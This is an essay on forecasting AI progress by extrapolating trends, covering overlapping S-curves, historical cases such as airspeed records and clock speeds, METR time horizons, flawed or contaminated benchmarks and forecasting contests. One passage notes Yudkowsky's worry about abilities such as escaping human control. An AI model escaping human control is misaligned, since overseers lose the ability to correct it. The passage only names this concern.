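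Even if every method of improving AI has a limit, progress as a whole can stay on a straight line for a long time. Suppose a new training method doubles the best models' capability on some measure once in its first year, twice in its second and once in its third, then adds nothing more, for a 16-fold gain in total. On a logarithmic scale, this is a small S-curve. If a new method with the same pattern arrives every two years and the gains multiply, each method's first year overlaps with the previous one's third, so capability doubles twice every year and the overall trend is a straight line on the same scale.

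| Year | Doublings from A | From B | From C | From D | Total for the year | Ability (starts at 1) | Ability if D never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | | | | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | | | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | | 2 | | | 2 | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | | 1 | 1 | | 2 | 512 | 512 |
| 6 | | | 2 | | 2 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 7 | | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| 8 | | | | 2 | 2 | 32,768 | 4,096 |

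From the second year on, ability quadruples every year, although no method works for more than three years. As one method slows down, the next is slowly starting, and their combined gains are enough to keep ability quadrupling. Someone who studied only method C in year 6 would correctly predict that it was about to stop working, but if D then arrived, they would be wrong to predict that the trend would end too.

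The line stays straight only if new methods keep arriving on time and each multiplies ability by as much as the one before. Methods A, B and C together bring ability to 4,096, and D must eventually raise it to 65,536, which in ordinary units adds 15 times as much as everything before it. If D arrives a year late, ability stays a year behind the old line. If it never arrives, growth halves in year 7 and then stops. The charts with and without D are identical up to year 6, so a forecaster cannot tell from the straight line whether D is coming.

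A steady supply of new methods is plausible when many people are looking for them and success pays well. It is more plausible if progress comes from dozens of small, overlapping improvements than from a few large ones, because a delay in one then barely affects the total. New methods can also arrive faster than before, as they apparently did when reasoning models appeared.

A new method won't necessarily arrive when the last one stops producing gains. AI research went through two "AI winters", long periods of reduced funding and interest, from roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. Even these are ambiguous evidence of stagnation, because computer chess improved steadily through both.

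### Two trends that outlasted the forecasts

Solar power is a popular example of a trend that forecasters underestimated. Alexander reproduces a chart that compares actual solar deployment with the projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook. In edition after edition, the projection levels off soon after publication while actual deployment keeps climbing. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010 to more than 1,000 gigawatts in 2022, doubling about every two and a half years.

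Errors of this kind grow quickly. If annual installations grow 30% a year and a forecaster assumes they will stay flat, the forecast for the fifth year is too low by a factor of 3.7. The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on assumed policies, not as predictions. That is a partial defence, although many readers used them as predictions.

Fertility is a similar case with a downward trend. Alexander shows United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow or stop, but the rates kept falling. South Korea's fertility rate dropped from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. It rose to 0.75 in 2024, and Alexander accepts that the decline there may have ended, although it continues in Colombia and Chile. The UN was right that the decline had to slow at some point, because a birth rate cannot fall below zero,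 but it expected this too early.

### Two trends that stopped

Straight-line forecasts of airspeed records would have been too low at some points and too high at others. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured how fast the official record for crewed aircraft rose. Until the mid-1950s, it rose by an average of 16 mph a year. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 mph, raising the record in one flight by as much as 19 years of progress at the old rate. From then until 1965, the record rose by 129 mph a year.

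Extending the old line from the 1955 record of 822 mph would have given a forecast of about 980 mph for 1965, but the actual record was 2,070 mph. Extending the new line to 1976 would have given about 3,490 mph. The record set that year was 2,193 mph, and it still stands.

Alexander attributes the end of the trend partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop something faster. A faster method already existed. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane, flew at 4,519 mph, but this didn't count as the same kind of record because the plane was launched in mid-air from another aircraft. Nobody paid to turn that method into a faster conventional aircraft, so a trend that depends on new methods can end even when the next one exists.

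Lindy's law doesn't give a clear answer here either, because its prediction depends on when the trend is said to have started. In 1965 the fast trend was nine years old, which gives a median end date of 1974, but counting from the first official record in 1906 gives 2024. The fast growth actually ended almost at once. Land speed records followed a similar pattern. AI Impacts (2019) found that their growth jumped from 1.8 to 164 mph a year around the time jet-propelled vehicles appeared, but nobody has beaten the record set in 1997.

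Processor clock speed is the case closest to AI. It is the number of basic cycles a chip completes each second, and from the mid-1980s raising it was the main way to make computers faster. Around the end of 2000, AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted that Intel's new Pentium 4 design would reach 8 to 10 gigahertz within five years. The previous design had become almost nine times faster over its life, and the article argued that the new one should improve similarly.

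By late 2004 Intel had given up on selling a 4-gigahertz Pentium. Internet News' *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans* reported that faster single-core chips used too much power and produced too much heat. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to C × V² × F, where C is the capacitance it switches, V is the voltage and F is the clock speed. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, which offset the higher clock speeds. Once they could no longer lower the voltage much, each increase in speed meant a similar increase in heat. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

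Computers continued to improve. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. The trends in transistor counts and clock speed came from the same industry and looked equally reliable in 2000, but a forecaster would have done well by extending the transistor trend and failed by extending the clock speed trend.

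### How Alexander chose his cases

Alexander calls his list of failed forecasts a "Hall of Fame" of misidentified S-curves, so he plainly chose the entries for their errors. Besides forecasts of solar power and fertility, it includes an S-curve that a team at the Wharton business school fitted to METR's time horizons. The list shows that people can predict the end of a trend too early and that institutions can repeat the mistake for years, but not how often this happens, because it leaves out people who correctly predicted a slowdown. Outside the list, Alexander discusses airspeed records as an example of how a trend ends.

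Slowdowns that were predicted too early are also easier to notice than those predicted correctly. A chart of flat forecasts beneath a steeply rising line is memorable, whereas a correct forecast of a slowdown produces two overlapping curves. World population, for example, has grown by a billion people roughly every 12 years since the 1960s, so its percentage growth has been slowing for decades, but few people share charts of that.

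There are fewer independent cases than there appear to be. Twenty editions of the same energy report share methods and assumptions, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to twenty. The airspeed and clock-speed cases have the opposite bias, because people remember those trends because they stopped.

A fair test would choose the trends before anyone knew how they ended. Farmer and Lafond's test comes closest but falls short. It also measured costs, such as the price of solar panels, rather than performance, such as the speed of aircraft or the capability of AI. The evidence supports some confidence that an established technology trend will continue for the next few years, but it does not provide a probability that a seven-year-old trend in AI will.

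### Trends without explanations

Some critics argue that a trend is not evidence about the future unless the forecaster can explain what causes it and why that cause will continue. The physicist David Deutsch has compared forecasting a trend without such an explanation to saying that a wizard did it.

Extrapolations of two trends can contradict each other. Suppose a company has yearly revenue of $30 billion that grows tenfold each year, while world output is $110 trillion and grows by 3% a year. If both trends continued for four years, the company's revenue would be $300 trillion and world output would be about $124 trillion. The extrapolations can't both be right. Neither chart shows which trend will change, but knowing how companies and economies work settles the question immediately.

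An unexplained trend is still some evidence about the future. People predicted eclipses from regular cycles long before they understood gravity. Laplace's argument shows why a record of survival can count, since a fragile trend would probably have broken earlier. How much it counts depends on how similar the coming years are to the past ones, which an explanation can help us judge. For example, a driver who has covered 100 metres safely should not expect to cover another 100 if there is a wall 10 metres ahead.

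Defenders of extrapolation reply that explanations usually leave out more solutions than obstacles. Analysts can identify the obstacles a current method faces by studying it, but they can't list methods that nobody has invented yet. Forecasts based on known causes therefore tend to underestimate progress. In the example with four training methods, the analyst in year 6 understands A, B and C perfectly but still underestimates progress because the model leaves out D.

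This reply explains why trend followers can be right even when they give bad reasons for their forecasts. An obvious weakness is that people can use "something new will turn up" to defend any extrapolation. Someone who used it to predict that clock speeds would keep rising would have been wrong, because the new thing that turned up improved computers in a different way. The reply also leaves open how long the next method will take to arrive.

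The cases suggest that the reply is more convincing under two conditions. The first is that people are still willing to pay for the next improvement, as they no longer were for airspeed. The second is that different methods can improve the plotted quantity. Adding processors to a chip raises its total computing power without making any of them run faster, so computing power met this condition and clock speed did not. On the first condition, AI companies clearly still want more capable models. Whether a time horizon or a benchmark score meets the second depends on what it measures.

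## What the plotted number measures, and what it leaves out

A straight-line forecast usually claims both that the metric will stay on its line and that we can use its future value to judge something we care about, such as which jobs AI systems could do or how dangerous they would be. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts the first claim for world economic output but rejects the second. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of his debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he expects output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. If he is right, a forecaster who extends that line will be correct every year until then and get no warning.

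### Choosing the graph after the event

The debate was about Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Its basic argument was that a slightly worse AI system would come before any extremely capable one and would already have very large effects.

Yudkowsky replied that people can nearly always find something gradual in the history of an invention once they know how it turned out. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so, but its power output was not close to that of a working power station. AlphaGo added only a little new technology to earlier Go programs, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. Whether that progress looks smooth or sudden depends on whether the graph plots techniques or playing strength.

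Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the objection that progress can look gradual in retrospect to someone who knows which metric to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time. Having many metrics to choose from makes this easy. Suppose there are 20 plausible metrics, each with a one-in-five chance of staying on its line through some important event by luck. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Real metrics tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, but a straight line found by searching afterwards is still weak evidence.

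The remedy is to name the graph in advance. In the example, a forecaster who picks one metric beforehand has only a 20% chance of succeeding by luck. The forecaster should also fix the version of the test, the models that count and the start date, since each could otherwise be chosen later. Kwa and colleagues published their time-horizon chart in 2025, so forecasters can test its line against later models.

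People who expect sudden jumps need the same discipline. A forecaster who says "the trend may continue or it may break" deserves no credit when it breaks, because that prediction fits every outcome. But naming the graph in advance only helps with the first claim, since a forecaster can name a metric years ahead, predict it perfectly and still not know what its values mean.

### What a height on the chart means

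If Anyone Builds It, the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of pᵢ at position i, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity has tended to fall smoothly as companies trained larger models on more text, which makes it easy to extrapolate. But nobody can work out from a predicted perplexity how well a model will play chess, so developers have to train the model and test it. The website argues that the same is true of the ability to kill everyone, which is far more dangerous to discover by testing.

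A smooth metric can hide a sudden change when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The improvement from 95% to 99% looks modest on a chart of single-step accuracy, but it turns a system that almost always fails into one that often works. Someone who knew the number of steps could predict this, but for most real tasks nobody knows that number or how often a model can notice and repair its own mistakes.

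Researchers can partly answer the objection by measuring how perplexity relates to other scores. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* did this for several sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It fitted a trend between each model's benchmark accuracy and its cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and then used scaling laws to project the loss of larger models. This gives a forecast of benchmark scores, as long as the benchmarks exist and current models have started to improve on them. The forecaster still has to connect those scores to events in the world.

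### Metrics in units of real work

A better reply is to plot a quantity in units people already understand. An eight-hour time horizon refers to a day of human work, but few people could say what a model with a perplexity of 8 can do.

Even so, the meaning is narrower than it first appears. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR warns that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Some work is only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. For less critical work, a simple calculation shows what else matters. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, checking the model's attempt takes c hours, and the person has to redo the whole task if the model fails. With a success rate of p, the expected human time is

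c + (1 − p)t,

which is less than t only if p is greater than c/t. At the 50% horizon, delegation saves time only if checking takes less than half as long as doing the work. On a two-hour task with a half-hour check, the expected saving is half an hour. This assumes that the check catches every failure.

Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. METR points out that a better model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Very long horizons are also ambiguous. A three-year horizon might mean that a system can carry out a three-year project with the feedback a manager would normally give an employee, or with no feedback. METR's suite contains no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a person, so we can't tell from its results which meaning is right.

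A score can also measure paid work directly. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. The projects include architectural drawings, animations and music. The score is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the original professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% (6 projects) to 15.8% (38 projects) in less than a year.

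METR's time horizon assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, as is generally true in software. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or even rose slightly with the time professionals took. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Fitting METR's formula to these results would give a β close to zero and no meaningful length at which success crossed 50%. Hours of human work are therefore a useful unit of difficulty for software but a poor one for remote work in general.

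Tests of "real work" can also produce very different scores. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three such tests. In February 2026, the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. The tests differ in subject, task length and grading method, so none of these percentages is the share of the economy that AI could automate.

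All three tests give the model one fixed set of instructions and grade one set of results, whereas real clients answer questions, change their minds and ask for revisions. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, while the jobs themselves remain. They also expect progress on the tests to go along with practical usefulness, which no one can claim for perplexity alone. Real units answer the website's objection fairly well for isolated tasks like those in the test, but not for the abilities that worry Yudkowsky most, such as escaping human control, because completing freelance projects doesn't measure them.

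### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Extrapolation is especially difficult when current systems cannot do a task at all. In an essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that past trends are a good guide to progress on tasks AI can already partly do. On other tasks, past scores are all close to zero, so a line through them could put success decades or centuries away even if the missing ability is about to appear.

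Erdil's examples are forecasts by people who assumed that all future AI would resemble the AI of their time. In a 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers' abilities ultimately depended on programmers writing rules for every contingency. Neural networks soon learned tasks nobody could write rules for. Economists then began describing AI as a machine for making predictions, which suited the systems of the mid-2010s but not those that generate text and images. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, listing what AI could and couldn't do, left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, all of which were prominent by 2025.

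He makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows:

- Language models can affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks.
- Automation saves 30% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour is half of their total cost, so they become 15% cheaper, which corresponds to a productivity gain of 17.6%.
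- Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%.

The result is proportional to the initial 20%, which comes from a 2023 study of language models. If AI learned enough new tasks to raise that share to 60%, the same calculation would give 2.4%. Erdil accepts the estimate for a technology that is merely a better language model but doesn't expect AI to remain so limited for ten years.

Most of these examples show that people often overlook abilities that don't exist yet. That is a slightly different mistake from a wrong straight-line forecast, which fits a line to a measured quantity. A closer example is from 2012, when the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in 20 years, and extrapolated their answers to a date a century or more away.

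Erdil instead estimates how hard a task is from the resources the human brain uses. He puts these at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ over 30 years of learning. AI developers can already match both figures, so he infers that they still lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution used at most about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one. Erdil assumes that the computing needed to find a suitable algorithm lies between what people have already used, perhaps as much as 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, with each power of ten equally likely. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers, which gives a 20% chance of finding a suitable algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

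This method can produce a forecast even when past scores are all zero, but the result depends heavily on the upper limit. Replacing 10⁴⁵ with 10³⁶ would raise the forecast from 20% to 50%, and nothing in the data rules out the smaller limit.

Erdil said remote work had no good benchmark and expected current systems to do very badly at it. The first scores on the Remote Labor Index, which appeared later, were very low, as he expected. The rise to 15.8% within a year also fits his warning about low scores, although not all of the rise came from better models.

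### How a faulty test bends the line

A line can bend because the test has faults, even if ability is improving steadily. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated one such apparent slowdown, in which the best score on the benchmark's 500 programming problems rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Each problem comes from a real change to open-source software, and a model passes if its code satisfies tests it cannot see.

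OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original. For example, one test required a specific function name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't mention.

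The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The table shows how this would affect the scores of a series of imaginary models whose odds of success on the other 418 problems triple with each release, up to the fourth. The fifth model is no better at programming than the fourth, but it has learned the hidden requirements of 60 flawed problems from its training data.

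| Model | Success on the other 418 problems | Log-odds | Score on all 500 problems | Log-odds of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 42% | −0.33 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.10 | 63% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.20 | 75% | 1.11 |
| 4 | 96% | 3.30 | 81% | 1.43 |
| 5 | 96% | 3.30 | 93% | 2.53 |

Across the first four models, ability rises by 1.10 at each step, but the measured log-odds rise by 0.85, then 0.59, then 0.31. Bad test items cause this slowdown, which a forecaster would see as an S-curve. The fifth model then seems to restore the old rate of progress, even though ability has not improved.

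Leaks of this kind have happened. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each sometimes reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. This shows that the models had seen some of the material during training, but not how many points that added to their scores.

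Scores have since passed the supposed ceiling. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reported 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. If that covers all 500 problems, the model failed only 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have memorized or guessed the hidden requirements, or the flaws may have been less serious than the engineers thought. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the rise from 80.9% is a poor measure of how much better models became at programming.

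OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review.

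Tests that demand unstated details lower the score, while tests that check too little raise it by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers named weak checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Subtracting 30% from the maximum score therefore wouldn't correct for these faults. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review identified as faulty.

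The way researchers run and grade a test can also change the trend. Brand and Burnham report that models in the first round of the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project. The newest models had up to 24 hours, better software and a second AI agent to criticise their work. This setup is closer to how people would use the models, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% includes its effect. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, but a chart of its scores would have shown a sharp acceleration that was mostly false.

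### Joining an old test to a new one

When a test wears out, a forecaster who wants a long record has to join its scores to those from a replacement. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined this using models that had taken both the old and new versions of a test. He fitted the line

new score = α + β × old score,

with both scores on a suitable scale. If β is 1, the new test moves every score up or down by the same amount, and the trend keeps its slope. Any other value changes the slope as well.

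For seven models with horizons on both of METR's task suites, Costa found a β of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and the doubling time shrinks by a factor of 1.21. METR's old estimate of the doubling time since 2024 would fall from 109 days to 90, close to the 89 days METR found with the new suite. The two figures agree partly because both use METR's data.

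Costa's second comparison used six models that had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. β was 0.98 with log-odds, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with the logarithms of the percentages. Depending on the scale, an analyst could conclude that the new test preserves the old slope or doubles it. Log-odds suit scores with a maximum, but Costa notes that this doesn't make them the only correct choice. With so few models, either comparison could reliably detect a departure of β from 1 only if it were at least about 25%. Detecting a departure of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 models.

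A straight-line forecast depends on the distances between models on the joined scale, and leaked questions can distort those distances even if they leave the order of the models almost unchanged. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 64 benchmarks into one capability scale to measure how quickly AI of a given quality was getting cheaper. Ten of the benchmarks linked older models to newer ones, and six of those showed signs of possible contamination. Removing the six left the ranking of models nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of three statistical methods, it roughly halved the part of the price decline that came from rising capability. Under the third, the effect was much smaller and statistically uncertain.

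### How much independent evidence there is

Costa originally wanted to forecast capability from training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. He assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found that only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. The gaps follow companies' decisions about what to disclose, so a forecaster can't safely treat them as random.

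The capability data also came mostly from one source. Of 71 quantitative records, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These 52 share tasks and methods, so an error in METR's approach could affect all of them. They may also cover only 26 systems, with two figures per system, because METR publishes both a 50% and an 80% horizon. Counting both could overstate the evidence, since METR explains that they come from the same fitted curve and are not fully independent estimates.

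The 73% applies to Costa's selection, not to AI measurement as a whole. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems partly for the compute analysis he had planned, which made METR's horizons prominent from the start. Zhu used a much larger table of 4,605 scores, with 23% from Epoch AI's own evaluations, 34% from other public leaderboards and 26% from the models' developers. Forecasters have more varied evidence about test scores than Costa's figure suggests, but they still depend heavily on METR for measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

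## Forecasts of AI test scores compared with the results

Benchmark scores are easy to compare with forecasts, though they may be a poor guide to what an AI system can do at work. Companies report their scores on known dates, and several groups recorded their forecasts years in advance. Some of these forecasts extend a line through earlier scores, while others rest on judgement, which may consider the trend among many other factors. The two kinds of forecast have been wrong in different ways.

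### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier. The other two tested how well systems recognize actions in videos and classify images altered to mislead them. Forecasters gave probabilities for the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years.

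*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. For MATH, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. For MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both results were far out in the tails of the predicted ranges, so the forecasters had been too confident. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, and only recognition of altered pictures improved more slowly.

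The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range the forecasters could enter, which partly excuses their errors. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. But he was 90% sure that Minerva's score would still have been above his 95th percentile for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record that did not face this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026, and the score passed that level four years early.

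Steinhardt suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contest's forecasters, but he has no forecasts from them to prove it. He had been surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025. One of his doctoral students, Alexander Wei, predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Minerva passed 30% within a year, and OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024, so Wei's forecast was at least 65 points too low. The 30% figure comes from Wei's recollection in July 2025, when he announced an OpenAI model's gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad.

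### What a line would have given in 2021

Extrapolating a straight line would not have made the MATH forecast accurate. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) and extrapolated its scores against model size. The smallest GPT-2 model they tested had 0.1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and scored 5.4%. The largest had 1.5 billion and scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives their estimate of about 10³⁵ parameters. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

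For a model with Minerva's 540 billion parameters, the same line gives a score of about 10%. The other 40 points came mostly from changes in method. Google trained Minerva further on technical writing and had it write out its reasoning. It also had the model attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite for written-out reasoning, with models becoming less accurate when they wrote out a solution before answering. Their line's forecast was far too low, but they were right that progress would need new methods.

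Extrapolating the record score in a straight line would have been less accurate than the forecasters' prediction of 12.7% for June 2022. The record was 6.9% when the benchmark appeared in March 2021 and was still 6.9% in August, so the extrapolation also gives 6.9% for June 2022.

MMLU had a longer record, but the forecast depended on which models the line went through. GPT-3 (July 2020) scored 43.9%, and the question-answering model UnifiedQA (October 2020) scored 48.9%. A line through those two points reaches about 90% by June 2022. A line from GPT-2 (February 2019), which scored 32.4%, to UnifiedQA reaches about 66% by the same date, very close to the actual 67.5%. The line covering the longer period was the more sensible choice, though a forecaster could reasonably have distrusted any line through two models.

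When a benchmark has no useful trend of its own, a forecaster can look at how scores on other benchmarks changed soon after they appeared. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed to LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in 16 months. One precedent would have justified a much wider range than the forecasters gave, though not a confident forecast of 50%.

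### A line and a judgement for 2023

Minerva gave MATH a second point. In July 2022, Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, published forecasts for the following June together with his reasoning. One of his estimates was a literal straight line. He put the past rate of progress at 2.9 points a month, which gives 85.1% when continued for a year. (The exact dates give a slightly lower rate and a forecast of 83%.)

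He did not trust the straight-line extrapolation, because scores on other benchmarks had often jumped at first and then risen more slowly. He guessed that progress on MATH would be 60% as fast as before, which gave a score of 71%. He also listed possible improvements one by one, such as training on more mathematical text or choosing better among a model's answers, and again got 71%. After looking at Metaculus, a site that combines the forecasts of many users, he settled on a median forecast of 73%.

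*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the result as 69.6%. Steinhardt's judgement-based forecast was 3 points too high, and the straight-line forecast was 15 points too high. Fitting the line to log-odds, which is usually better for scores with a maximum, would have given 88%. Changing the scale could not help much, because the line was fitted to only two data points, separated by a single jump. Its slope mostly reflected how long it took for Minerva to appear.

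For MMLU, the no-slowdown forecast of 89% was closer to GPT-4's score of 86.4% than Steinhardt's median of 82% was. But the 89% also involved some judgement. Steinhardt started from 74.2%, a score no model had yet reached, because he assumed that someone would soon combine Minerva's strength in science with the broader knowledge of another model, Chinchilla. Adding his estimated 1.2 points a month to the actual record of 67.5% gives 82%, about 4 points too low.

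Hypermind's forecasters made new predictions the same summer. Their median for MATH in July was 64.1%, about 5 points too low. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, and the result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had written at the time that the MMLU forecast looked too low.

The contest's rules also affected which forecasts looked right. The paper that reported the 69.6% score described a way of choosing among answers that added about 10 points, but the method used training data that the rules did not allow. Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that let it run code, which the rules also excluded because they did not allow calculators. With a slightly later deadline and looser rules, the literal straight-line extrapolation would have looked very accurate.

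Steinhardt graded his reasoning as well as his numbers. He had named most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but he forgot that companies would train larger models on more data and that some changes might lower the score. For example, the new record-holder, a version of GPT-4, had received much less extra mathematical training than Minerva. Some of these mistakes cancelled out, so his 3-point error probably makes the method look more precise than it was.

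### Experts and superforecasters

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants were either experts in one of these subjects or superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall and clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply sceptical of technology in general.

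Google released Minerva during the tournament, and the superforecasters had to revise their forecasts abruptly. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, barely above the score Google was about to publish. The AI experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. o1 reached about 95% in September 2024. Steinhardt ranks the experts above the superforecasters on these benchmarks but notes that the experts may have heard about Minerva sooner.

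One participant in the tournament warned against underestimating future progress, citing Steinhardt's contest, where the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. Both groups' forecasts were still too low on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

A later survey by the institute had a similar outcome. It asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, which matched the forecast for 2030 and made the forecast for 2026 at least 19 points too low. The benchmark adds new problems over time, and models may score lower on those,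 but the institute will count the 33%.

Knowing a subject well does not prevent this mistake, although making formal forecasts may reduce it. In 2022 Steinhardt thought AI researchers were worse than ordinary forecasters at predicting AI scores, but by 2023 he had largely reversed that view. His earlier impression came from casual conversations, whereas the researchers in the tournament wrote down numbers and could earn a little money for being right. He adds that researchers who volunteer to forecast may be better at it than those who don't.

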